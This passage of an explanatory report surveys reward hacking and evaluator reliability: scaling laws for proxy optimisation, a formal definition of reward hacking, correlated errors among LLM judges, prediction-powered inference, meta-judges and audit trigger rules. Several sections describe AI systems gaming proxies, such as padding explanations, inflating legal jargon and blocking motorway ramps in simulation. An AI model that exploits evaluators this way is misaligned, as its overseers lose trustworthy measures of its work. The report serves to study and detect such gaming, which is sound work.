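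Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much training data a reward model needs. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The peak gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. This formula fitted much better than growth in line with M or √M, though for the smallest proxy log M fitted equally well. Their theory also implies that developers should increase optimisation only in line with log M, because going further risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

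In simulated environments, researchers can calculate the true reward exactly. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, did this for simple tasks, such as moving around a grid, with many pairs of true and proxy rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. In their geometric explanation, the agent can improve both rewards at first, but eventually it reaches a limit on what is possible in the environment. It can then raise the proxy only by moving along that limit, which may lower the true reward.

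*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. Software could score the explanations exactly because it could list every set of facts that was just enough to determine the decision. Training on the exact score raised true reward from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. The team then trained the same model with several faulty evaluators.

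One evaluator checked whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision, but didn't penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when three would do. Its proxy score reached 0.940 while its true reward fell to 0.667. Another evaluator checked only whether the model had named the right decision. Almost every answer got full marks from the start, so 137 of the 150 training steps taught the model nothing, and true reward ended at 0.714. Both evaluators had stopped being informative, but the first needs a penalty for irrelevant facts, while the second needs a finer scale.

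Arunkumar and colleagues could partly predict these outcomes before training. They gave each evaluator pairs of explanations and counted how often it preferred the worse one. The evaluator that ignored padding preferred the worse explanation 20.8% of the time, and the one that checked only the decision preferred it 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. They also recorded whether each evaluator tended to score too high or too low, because evaluators that scored too high did more damage at the same error rate. In ten repeat tests, training with the evaluator that ignored padding always gave a lower true reward than training on the exact score, but the size of the difference varied too much to predict.

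True reward doesn't always rise before it falls. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of a legal reasoning model, accuracy on a small test set dropped from 50% to 33% between training steps 15 and 45, while the proxy score rose. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set was 43 percentage points lower than at the start, and the answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. The correlation between proxy and true reward stayed near zero during training, so an alarm set to detect a fall in correlation might never have gone off. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists other possible patterns, including steady improvement and a decline followed by a recovery. It gives the example of a proxy that always scores too high by the same amount but still ranks every output correctly, so optimising against it does no harm.

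Human ratings give some evidence on small amounts of optimisation. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, estimate the gain as

A × √KL + B × KL.

A is √2 times the correlation between the score and human ratings, multiplied by the ratings' standard deviation. B describes how the curve bends, which can happen, for example, because people like the highest-scoring outputs less than the overall trend suggests. The curve has the same shape as the best-of-n curve, with β equal to −B. Two evaluators with a correlation of 0.6 would have the same A. If B were 0.2 for one and −0.8 for the other, their gains at a KL divergence of 0.10 would be about 0.29 and 0.19 standard deviations.

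Adding B to A made the predictions more accurate on human-rated summaries, translations and stories. But Choi and colleagues tested only KL divergences up to 0.10, and by Gao's formula even choosing the better of two answers produces a divergence of 0.19. The method can help a team decide whether mild optimisation is worthwhile, but it can't show where true quality will peak.

### A definition of reward hacking

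A poor result after optimisation isn't always reward hacking. A score that never had anything to do with quality would also give poor results, and so would training that simply failed. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore define reward hacking relative to a reference policy, which is a normal way of behaving, such as typical human driving or a language model before optimisation. The definition has two conditions:

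- The proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces.
- A policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the reference policy.

In one simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, a few self-driving cars help to control traffic. The proxy is average speed, and the true goal is a short total commute time. Under normal driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. When the researchers optimised for average speed, the self-driving cars learned to block the ramps onto the motorway. Traffic already on the motorway sped up, but the cars on the ramps couldn't move, and total commute time rose to about 25 times the reference level.

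The second condition sets a clear threshold but leaves out some harmful cases. In the best-of-n example above, the gain with 60,000 answers was 0.66, down from a peak of 1.0. This wouldn't count as reward hacking because the result is still better than no optimisation, even though a third of the peak gain was lost. To catch such cases, a team could compare an optimised system with earlier versions as well as with the starting point.

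Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a minimum for the gain in true reward. If both gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) ÷ r,

where r is the correlation under the reference policy. The term χ² measures how much the optimised policy differs from the reference policy in the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there. Suppose r is 0.9 and the proxy score has risen by 2 standard deviations. If χ² is 5, true reward must have risen by at least 1.1 standard deviations. If χ² is 25, the minimum is −0.2, so the formula no longer guarantees any improvement. A high correlation on ordinary outputs thus says little about a system whose behaviour has moved far from them.

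The formula suggests penalising χ² during training. In the traffic simulation, this cut total commute time to about half the reference level. In the chat experiment, true reward started at 16.4. It fell to 9.2 after training without a penalty, but rose to 16.9 with the χ² penalty and 16.8 with the usual KL penalty. The results with a penalty are for the strength that gave the highest true reward, which would be harder to identify for a developer who can't measure true reward. The chat experiment also used a larger reward model as the true reward, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could exploit that model too.

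Many different proxies can have a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward, and some are much easier to exploit than others. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) therefore trains a policy against the worst proxy with a given correlation. In worst-case tests across several environments, this approach consistently did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

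### Why correlation is an imperfect alarm

The correlation can fall towards zero while true quality continues to rise. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows this by treating optimisation as selection. Majka and El-Mhamdi keep only the outputs that score above a threshold, raise the threshold, and examine how quality and the correlation change among the remaining outputs. They distinguish four outcomes.

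| Form of Goodhart's law | Correlation among the remaining outputs | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Falls towards zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some limit short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls towards its minimum |

The fall is benign when quality and error both follow bell curves and quality varies more than error does. Suppose the correlation is 0.90 over all outputs. Among the top-scoring 1%, it is about 0.54, but those outputs' average quality is 2.4 standard deviations above the overall mean. Among the top 1 in 10,000, the correlation is 0.42 and the average quality is 3.6 standard deviations above the mean. The correlation falls because the selected outputs all have similar scores, an effect called range restriction. An auditor who reacted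 only to the correlation might replace an evaluator that was still picking out excellent work.

In the strong form, selection makes quality worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which very large errors are much more common than very high quality, and the largest errors tend to occur on poor outputs. A very high score is then more likely to come from a large error than from good work. Their results apply as the threshold rises without limit, so they don't show how soon a real system would reach this stage. To find out, a team would have to label some of the highest-scoring outputs.

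The correlation can also stay high while quality falls. If every output became 10 points worse but its score stayed the same, the correlation within each period would not change. A team therefore needs to track both the correlation and the average gold label, using graders whose standards stay the same. If the correlation falls but the average label rises, there may be nothing wrong. If scores rise while the average label falls, the team should stop optimising against the score, whatever the correlation is.

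### A record internal score

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how this problem arose in an Amazon system that trains language models without human help. The system improved a 30-billion-parameter model for a public reasoning competition. In each of four rounds, eight AI agents tried different changes to the training data and methods, and a coordinating agent used the results to plan the next round. The system had an internal test score and could also check the competition's public leaderboard.

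| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The internal and leaderboard scores rose together until round 3, when the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, the model's weakest area. The model's internal score on these puzzles, long stuck at about 0.65, rose to 0.82. The overall internal score hit a record, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. Over all five rows of the table, the correlation between the two scores is still 0.88, because both rose in the early rounds. Comparing round-to-round changes reveals the problem much sooner.

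The agents also tested the link directly by giving equation puzzles less weight in training. The internal score on those puzzles fell, but the leaderboard score didn't get worse. This is stronger evidence of a weak link than a low correlation, which could have come from the narrow range of leaderboard scores. The coordinating agent then told the others to look for changes that might lower the internal score but improve the leaderboard score. The final model scored 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry, and ranked eighth of about 4,000 on 1 June 2026.

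The coordinating agent had fixed instructions to trust the leaderboard over the internal score and to treat a gap between them as a warning, so the system's change of strategy was a less independent discovery than Shi and colleagues suggest. They ran the campaign only once, and the one-point gain in the last round could be due to chance. The system had also used the leaderboard to choose between strategies, which made the leaderboard a target too. A test on puzzles not used for those choices would give better evidence of how much the model had improved.

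## Can one evaluator be trusted to check another?

One evaluator can check another only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. If a team uses a second LLM judge to check the first, it also needs to know how accurate the second judge is. Using a third judge to find out leads to a regress, because every added evaluator needs checking too.

Some studies of LLM judges check them against another model, whose own judgments then need checking. For *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored 15 of 54 code directories, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. Agreement with these "ground truth" labels is therefore mostly agreement with another model, as the paper acknowledges. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), which studies what an LLM judge needs to see, used a small language model to decide whether each of the judge's complaints pointed at the right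 part of a text, and no person audited those decisions. The paper advises readers to give more weight to its parallel results that don't depend on the small model, such as those scored against existing labels.

### When agreement is only shared error

Suppose three judges give pass/fail verdicts, each is right 80% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two of them are right is

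0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896,

or about 90%. If all three always err on the same answers, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and the second and third judges add nothing but cost. The middle row of the table shows a case in between, where half of each judge's errors fall on answers that mislead every judge and the other half are independent.

| Errors | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
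|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 98% |
| Half shared | 87% | 90% |
| All shared | 80% | 80% |

In the middle row, even a thousand judges could not do better than 90%, because voting can't correct a mistake that all the judges make.

High agreement between two judges may mean that they are accurate or that they share errors. Two judges that are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, agree on about 90% of verdicts. Two judges that are each right only 80% of the time can agree just as often if their errors overlap enough. A verdict shared by the first pair is almost always right, but one shared by the second pair is right about 83% of the time, hardly better than a single judge's verdict. The auditor needs gold labels to tell these cases apart.

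### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the wrong answers given by every pair of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the Helm leaderboard, which had 71 models, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

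The random baseline probably makes the overlap look somewhat more surprising than it is. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even people working independently would often choose the same one. Good models would also be counted as sharing a mistake when they agree on a correct answer that the key wrongly rejects. Even so, the models are no safer to use as checks on one another, because a tempting wrong answer can fool the judge as well as the model it grades.

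Choosing a judge from a different company helps only a little. When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to choose the same answer if they came from the same company, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 2.2 points on Helm, with other factors held constant. Accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often than weak ones did, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

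Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. The overstatement was often especially large for models from the judge's own company.

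Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the measure counts only the agreement beyond that:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

On yes/no questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on 82% of answers. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure, called CAPA, treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model was in each option.

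Goel and colleagues then had nine judges grade free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. After the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

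In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. If this trend has continued, a panel of today's best models gives less independent evidence than its size suggests. But both studies date from 2025 and measured similarity mainly on multiple-choice questions, so the overlap may differ for current models and for longer work such as code. Goel and colleagues also point out that the correlation they found doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores.

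### Correcting a score with known error rates

A small set of gold labels can correct a biased score, even if the judge itself stays as it is. The judge in the opening example, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, passed 260 of 1,000 answers when only 200 were good. Running the earlier formula backwards gives

true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here that is (0.26 − 0.1) ÷ 0.8 = 0.2, or 200 good answers. Subtracting 0.1 removes the 100 passes that the judge would have given if every answer had been bad. The remaining 160 are divided by 0.8 because the judge's pass rate is only 80 percentage points higher for good answers than for bad ones. The formula corrects the total but doesn't show which 80 of the 260 passes were undeserved, so it works for a leaderboard but not for filtering answers.

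The correction assumes that error rates measured on one sample hold on the next. Suppose the team measured them on last year's model, and a new model's bad answers are more convincing, so the judge's specificity is only 0.85. If 200 of the new model's 1,000 answers are good, the judge will pass 300. Correcting with the old error rates gives 250, and the team will report that the new model is five points better when it is no better. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating the error rates for each pair of model and judge.

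Estimating the judge's error rates from a small sample also limits the precision of the corrected pass rate, however many answers the judge grades. If the team estimated specificity from 100 bad answers, the estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Moving specificity by one standard error, to 0.87 or 0.93, would change the corrected rate in the example to about 17% or 23%. The result is even less precise with a weak judge, because if sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, the formula divides by 0.2, which multiplies any error in the observed pass rate by five.

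The formula sometimes gives an impossible result, which is a useful warning. If the judge passes only 8% of a new model's answers, the formula gives a true rate of −2.5%. A judge with a specificity of 0.9 should pass about 10% of answers even if all are bad, so unless the sample is small, the old error rates probably no longer apply.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and lets them differ between groups of outputs. This helps when, for example, a judge grades short answers well but long ones poorly. Each group then needs its own gold labels.

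Another approach is to remove a known bias, such as a preference for length, instead of measuring overall error rates. This works only if the preference is actually a bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested the approach on SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings, where length correlated with the ratings at 0.79. Correcting for length made the method worse at finding the best summaries, because people preferred longer ones too. The correction helped on another dataset, where the human labels did not favour length.

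The paper also reports a small loss on a third dataset, Nectar, where the correction reduced the share of the two best answers that the method found from 58% to 52%. But Nectar's rankings come from GPT-4, which rewards detail. The loss could mean that the correction removed useful information, or only that it moved the results away from GPT-4's preference for detail. Distinguishing between the two would require human labels.

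### What prediction-powered inference saves

Prediction-powered inference is a way to combine a few gold labels with many cheap verdicts without assuming that old error rates still hold. The judge grades a large sample of the new model's answers. People label a small random sample of the same model's answers, which the judge also grades. The estimate is

judge's pass rate on the large sample + (people's pass rate − judge's pass rate) on the small sample.

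Suppose the judge passes 260 of 1,000 answers, or 26%. In a further sample of 100, the judge passes 28 and people pass 22, a difference of 6 percentage points. Subtracting that difference from 26% gives an estimate of 20%. The human labels alone would have given 22%, because the small sample happened to contain more good answers than usual. The judge's higher pass rate on that sample, 28% compared with 26% on the 1,000 answers, shows this, and the method corrects for it.

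If the judge is poor, this calculation can be less precise than using the labels alone. A refined version therefore takes a weighted average of the first estimate and the labels-only result, with less weight on the first estimate when the judge's verdicts correlate weakly with the labels. In the example, the best weight on the first estimate is about 0.6, which gives 20.8%. The standard error falls from 4.0 points with labels alone to about 2.9, so the 100 labels give the same precision as roughly 194 would without the judge.

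Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on this saving. For pass/fail scores and a random sample of labels, no unbiased method can make each label worth more than

1 ÷ (1 − r²)

labels, where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels. More verdicts from the same judge can't raise this figure. They then showed that r² is at most 0.5 when the judge agrees with the gold labels at least half the time but no more often than the model gives good answers. In that case, a label is worth at most two, so the judge saves at most half of the labelling.

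The table applies the formula to a judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. It shows how many labels, combined with unlimited verdicts from the judge, would be as informative as 1,000 labels alone.

| Model's share of good answers | Labels needed with the judge |
|---|---|
| 20% | 470 |
| 50% | 360 |
| 90% | 610 |
| 95% | 750 |

The judge saves the fewest labels on the best model because most of its fail verdicts there are wrong. If 950 of 1,000 answers are good, the judge fails 45 of the 50 bad ones but also 95 good ones, so 95 of its 140 fail verdicts are wrong. A judge therefore saves the fewest labels when developers most want to save them, which is when they evaluate a new model that may be better than any available judge.

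A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge will save any labeling. If 90% of a model's answers are good and a judge passes 90% of them at random, the judge agrees with the gold labels 82% of the time and gets the average score exactly right. But its verdicts have zero correlation with the labels, so it saves nothing. High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. In the worst case, a judge that agrees with people on 90% of answers overstates one model's score by 10 points and understates another's by 10, which can reverse the order of two models nearly 20 points apart. To be sure of ranking models two points apart correctly, a team would need more than 99% agreement on each of them.

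A judge can even rank models better than itself in exactly the reverse order. Suppose the answer key for 100 yes/no questions comes from a judge that gets 80 right. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, so its true score is 85. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, so its true score is 95. The judge marks a model wrong whenever the model is right and the judge is not, so A loses 5 points and scores 95, while B loses 15 and scores 85. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens on yes/no questions when every model gets right everything the judge gets right.

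In experiments on two benchmarks, the most a label could be worth was usually less than two labels, and often much less. The main exception was a leading model judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's confidence instead of a plain pass-or-fail verdict helped slightly.

The limit assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, so it has exceptions. A judge with a reference answer has an easier job, as GPT-5 mini did when it graded GPT-5's mathematics. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, the maximum value of a label rises from two to four. Labelling different kinds of question separately can also help, though in their tests it rarely saved more than half of the labels for frontier models.

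### Checks with a known answer

A team can check an evaluator without relying on another one by using a case where the team already knows the right verdict. The simplest way to create such a case is to plant a known error in sound work, then see whether the evaluator catches it. Zhao and colleagues also knew the right verdict when they gave LLM judges only the opening of a solution, because no judge should accept a response that contains no answer.

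Planted errors can also give an estimate of how many real errors remain. Suppose an auditor hides 50 errors in a benchmark's tasks, and a checker finds 45 of them along with 18 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the checker has found 90% of both, so there were 20 real errors and 2 are left. But planted errors are often cruder than real ones. If the checker found only 30% of the real errors, there were 60 and 42 are left. The checker's results would be the same in both cases, so the auditor couldn't tell from them which estimate was right.

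Another way to check an evaluator's claim is to run code that tests it. A working hack proves that a benchmark has a flaw, even if nobody trusts the model that wrote the hack. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that reach their verdicts through explicit checks of this kind instead of only reading the answer. But a passing test shows only that the code does what the test requires, and someone still has to decide whether the test requires the right thing. The same gap exists in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, which argues that self-improving agents need fixed checks that give the same result every time, but also proposes a new judge that it has not evaluated.

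Known answers can also test the meta-evaluation. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) introduces sentinel metrics to test WMT's yearly comparison of translation metrics. Each sentinel has too little information to judge a translation properly. One uses only the source text, another only the reference translation, and the third only the translation being scored. If a meta-evaluation ranks such a metric highly, it is rewarding something other than the ability to judge translations.

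The source-only sentinel gives every translation of a text the same score, so its scores can't distinguish a good translation of that text from a bad one. It can still learn that people tend to rate translations of difficult texts lower. This improves its result in a meta-evaluation that pools translations of different texts, but not in one that compares only translations of the same text.

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) used the sentinels to compare ways of meta-evaluating metrics on single passages. In one of its four sets of results, the source-only sentinel ranked 13th and the reference-only sentinel 15th, ahead of metrics that use the translation. In the other three, both ranked 25th. The translation-only sentinel ranked between 6th and 16th. Its ranking is harder to interpret because fluent translations are often better, so a metric that measures fluency deserves some credit.

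A low rank for the sentinels rules out only the faults they were built to expose. The null agent is similarly limited because it can't show that a grader passes good work.

Using several different checkers is weaker than having a known answer, though often cheaper. Models from different companies share many errors, so it is likely to matter more that the checkers use different methods than that they come from different companies. A test suite, an LLM judge with a reference answer and a person reading the transcript fail for different reasons. Even when nobody knows which checker is right, their disagreements show reviewers where to look, as they did on Omni-MATH.

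### Models that judge judges

A meta-judge is a language model that grades another judge's verdict instead of the original answer. It receives the question, the answer and the verdict, usually with the judge's reasons. Depending on the method, it scores the verdict, picks the best of several or writes a new one. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys this work.

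One method in the survey, by Yuran Li and colleagues, has several models score each verdict and keeps only the verdicts above a threshold. On JudgeBench, this raised precision, the share of accepted verdicts that were right, by more than 15%. Part of such a gain can come from throwing out hard cases. If a judge gets 60 of 100 verdicts right and the method keeps 40, including 32 correct ones, precision rises from 60% to 80%, but 28 correct verdicts are lost and 60 answers have no verdict. The test was also small, with 350 verdicts.

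In another method, Meta-Rewarding, one model writes answers, judges them, judges its own judgements, and is trained on the results. Silva and colleagues report that the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The null model did far better on the same leaderboard with irrelevant text, so the rise is weak evidence of better answers. In later rounds of training, the model's agreement with people improved less. The meta-judge kept its position bias despite efforts to remove it, and the model tended to give so many high scores that it could no longer separate good answers from very good ones.

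A third study, by Chiyu Ma and colleagues, found that meta-judges were about as consistent as a strong single judge when irrelevant features changed, though they showed somewhat less position bias. Adding a judge without the bias had little effect unless the meta-judge could already recognise that judge and give it more weight.

Silva and colleagues call meta-judging promising in their survey's abstract but are more doubtful in its conclusion. They write that stacking models has limited value because the models share similar biases, and that meta-judges mostly check whether a verdict is consistent with its own reasons, not whether it is true. A clearly argued mistake could therefore pass. Meta-judges are more useful for catching careless verdicts, such as one that picks answer B when its reasons favour A.

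*SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a meta-judge to help distinguish models that score almost the same on saturated benchmarks, based on answers the models have already given. For each task, a judge first sorts eight models' answers into rough tiers. It then compares the answers two at a time in a knockout tournament, using a checklist and fixed principles such as correctness and clarity. After close matches, the meta-judge adds a more detailed item to the checklist. On one coding task, it replaced a vague item about handling details with specific checks, such as whether the program rejected 3.0 when the task called for an integer.

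SEAL needed about 12 model calls per task, while comparing every pair took 28. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, it cost about $59 instead of $174. Its rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 to 1.00 with those from the full set of comparisons, and it picked the same winner on all four benchmarks tested.

The full comparisons came from the same judge, GPT-5.5, so these figures show that SEAL obtains GPT-5.5's judgments with fewer resources, but not that those judgments are right. Chen and colleagues also repeated the HumanEval ranking four times and got nearly the same order each time, which is evidence of reliability but not validity. The judge and two of the eight models on HumanEval came from OpenAI, and Kim and colleagues found that judges could score models from their own company too highly.

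SEAL's advantage over simpler methods is also very small in some cases. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, its correlation with the full comparisons was 0.83, while scoring each answer separately gave 0.81. In a ranking of eight models, that difference is equivalent to swapping two neighbours. On HumanEval, scoring each answer separately did as well as SEAL and cost about $17.

The GSM8K results also leave it unclear what the new ranking measures. GPT-5.5's ranking had a correlation of −0.57 with the original ranking by correct answers, so the judge tended to prefer models with slightly fewer correct answers. The original scores were so close that chance could explain this. But the judge also voted on clarity and completeness, and those votes can decide the order when nearly every answer is correct. A ranking by clarity may be useful, but readers would probably mistake it for a ranking by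 mathematical ability. Human labels on a few dozen of the closest matches would show whether people see the same differences as the judge.

### People as the last check

The main reason to give people the last word is that many scores are meant to predict what people will accept. If a benchmark is meant to predict whether maintainers would use a piece of code, the maintainers' decision is very close to what it is meant to measure. People and models also make somewhat different mistakes, so people can catch errors that a panel of models would share. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of decisions that European executives face, concludes that human evaluation is the best way to assess models on open-ended tasks. The paper tested one leading model as a judge and found the biases that earlier studies had reported.

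But *EuroExec* acknowledges that another group of evaluators would give different numbers, and that adding new models becomes harder once the original experts are unavailable. Differences between evaluations can be large. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs that their own projects had previously accepted, and OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro disagreed on how many tasks were broken.

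Disagreement gives a rough estimate of how often labels are wrong. If two people label the same pass/fail cases and make independent errors at the same rate, then

error rate = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) ÷ 2.

Agreement of 82% implies that each person is wrong 10% of the time. A majority of three such people would be wrong only about 3% of the time. Both figures assume that errors are independent, but people share errors too. Labellers who follow the same ambiguous instructions may agree perfectly and all be wrong.

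Label errors can make a more accurate judge look worse than a less accurate one. Suppose 10% of the gold labels are wrong. A judge that is right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to the labellers', will agree with the labels only 86% of the time. A judge that has learned to copy the labellers, including their mistakes, will agree 100% of the time but be right only 90% of the time. An auditor who relied on agreement would choose the second judge. This could easily happen with judges trained on human preferences, if the people who gave those preferences and the people who wrote the gold labels were both impressed by confident or polished answers.

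The remedy is to treat disagreements between the judge and the labels as open questions. The first judge disagrees with the labels on 14% of cases, and in about two-thirds of those the label is wrong. An expert who reviewed these cases without knowing which verdict was the label could correct most of the errors. The second judge never disagrees with the labels, so reviewing disagreements would not expose its mistakes. To find them, someone would have to recheck some cases where the judge and the labels agree.

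Expert review becomes harder to get as models improve. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that the cost of writing questions that still separate the best models rises faster and faster, because few people have the necessary expertise. The same shortage affects labelling. If the available labellers are less accurate than the model they grade, Dorner and colleagues' limit applies to them as it does to an LLM judge, so even an unlimited number of their labels could at most double the value of each expert label.

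People sometimes disagree without anyone being wrong. Two editors may differ on whether a summary leaves out too much, and two physicians may weigh a treatment's risks differently. If auditors reduce such verdicts to a single gold label, they hide the disagreement and mark a judge down for siding with a large minority of experts. They can instead keep every labeller's verdict. Failing an answer that six of ten experts would pass is much weaker evidence of a faulty judge than failing one that all ten would pass.

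## How should audits be triggered, run and followed up?

A trigger rule needs a signal, a threshold, someone to watch the signal, and an action to take when the signal crosses the threshold. Teams should write the rule before they see any results, because people who like a new score can usually find a reason to ignore a warning. The table gives an example for each of the main signals.

| Signal | Threshold | Who watches | First action |
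|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | One confirmed gamed pass | The staff who run the evaluation | Read 50 more passing runs |
| Saturation | The five best scores are too close to separate statistically | The benchmark's maintainer | Read 50 failures that the best models share |
| Correlation with gold labels | A fall from 0.80 to below 0.66 | An analyst who didn't build the judge | Score the anchor set again |

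An engineer whose model has just set a record has little reason to question the result. El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that evaluation needs a clear owner and that engineering teams shouldn't own it alone, because the results help decide whether a company releases or withdraws a system.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose a team checks three signals every month, and each has a 5% chance of crossing its threshold when the evaluator is no worse than before. That makes 36 checks a year. If the signals are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

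1 − 0.95³⁶ = 0.84,

or 84%, and the team can expect 1.8 false alarms in an average year. If all three signals always moved together, the probability would be 46%. Real signals probably fall somewhere in between, because teams often calculate them from some of the same outputs.

Stricter thresholds would reduce false alarms but miss more real faults. To cut the yearly probability of at least one false alarm to 5%, the team would need a false alarm rate of about 0.14% per check. With 100 labels per period, the chance of detecting a true fall in correlation from 0.80 to 0.60 would then drop from about 80% to about 36%.

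A staged response lets the team keep the sensitive thresholds. An alarm starts a small review, and a full audit follows only if the review confirms the problem. Suppose 5% of a judge's passes are normally undeserved. After an alarm, people read 50 random passes and start a full audit if at least six are undeserved. The review will lead to a full audit less than 4% of the time if the judge hasn't changed, and about 95% of the time if the undeserved share has risen to 20%.

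At ten minutes per pass, the review takes just over eight hours. If a full audit takes 300 hours, a team that ran one after every alarm would spend about 540 hours a year on false alarms. Reviewing 50 passes first cuts this to about 35 hours and lowers the chance of at least one needless full audit in a year from 84% to about 7%.

The small review can also miss a real fault. If the undeserved share had risen only to 10%, the review would confirm it 38% of the time. Reading more passes would help, as would starting a full audit whenever the same signal raises a second alarm within a few months, whatever the small review finds.

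METR looks for gaming routinely rather than waiting for a warning sign. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each evaluation involves about 1,000 runs. Language models, a keyword search and METR's staff flag suspicious runs, then several people check those runs and decide whether to change the scores.

### Faults that raise no alarm

A trigger finds only faults that show up in the signal it monitors. The judge in the opening example gives a score of 26% when the true rate is 20%. If its error rates never change, its correlation with the gold labels can stay level for years, and the score is wrong even if no model games it. Audits before release and scheduled audits can catch a grader that is wrong but stable, because they compare its verdicts with gold labels even when nothing looks unusual. A team that already has an anchor set can also set a limit on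 the error rate itself, instead of watching only for changes.

Most of the effort in scheduled audits goes to evaluators that are working properly. A team that gives each of 12 evaluators a 40-hour audit every quarter uses 1,920 hours a year, roughly one person's full-time work. If one evaluator develops a fault that year, the team will find nothing in 47 of the 48 audits. Auditing once a year would take a quarter of the time, but a fault that appeared at a random time would go unnoticed for six months on average instead of six weeks.

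Wang and colleagues favour audits before release. They object to monitoring mainly because it can't reveal a flaw until a model has exploited it. Monitoring also adds overhead to every run, whereas an audit before release happens once per version.

An early audit can miss many errors. When FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, was released, its developers estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. By the time of that article, they knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. The share of problems found to be faulty eventually reached 42%.

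These weaknesses suggest using all three kinds of audit: a thorough one before release and after each revision, a small scheduled sample to catch stable faults, and triggered audits to catch sudden changes in between.

### Who should do the audit

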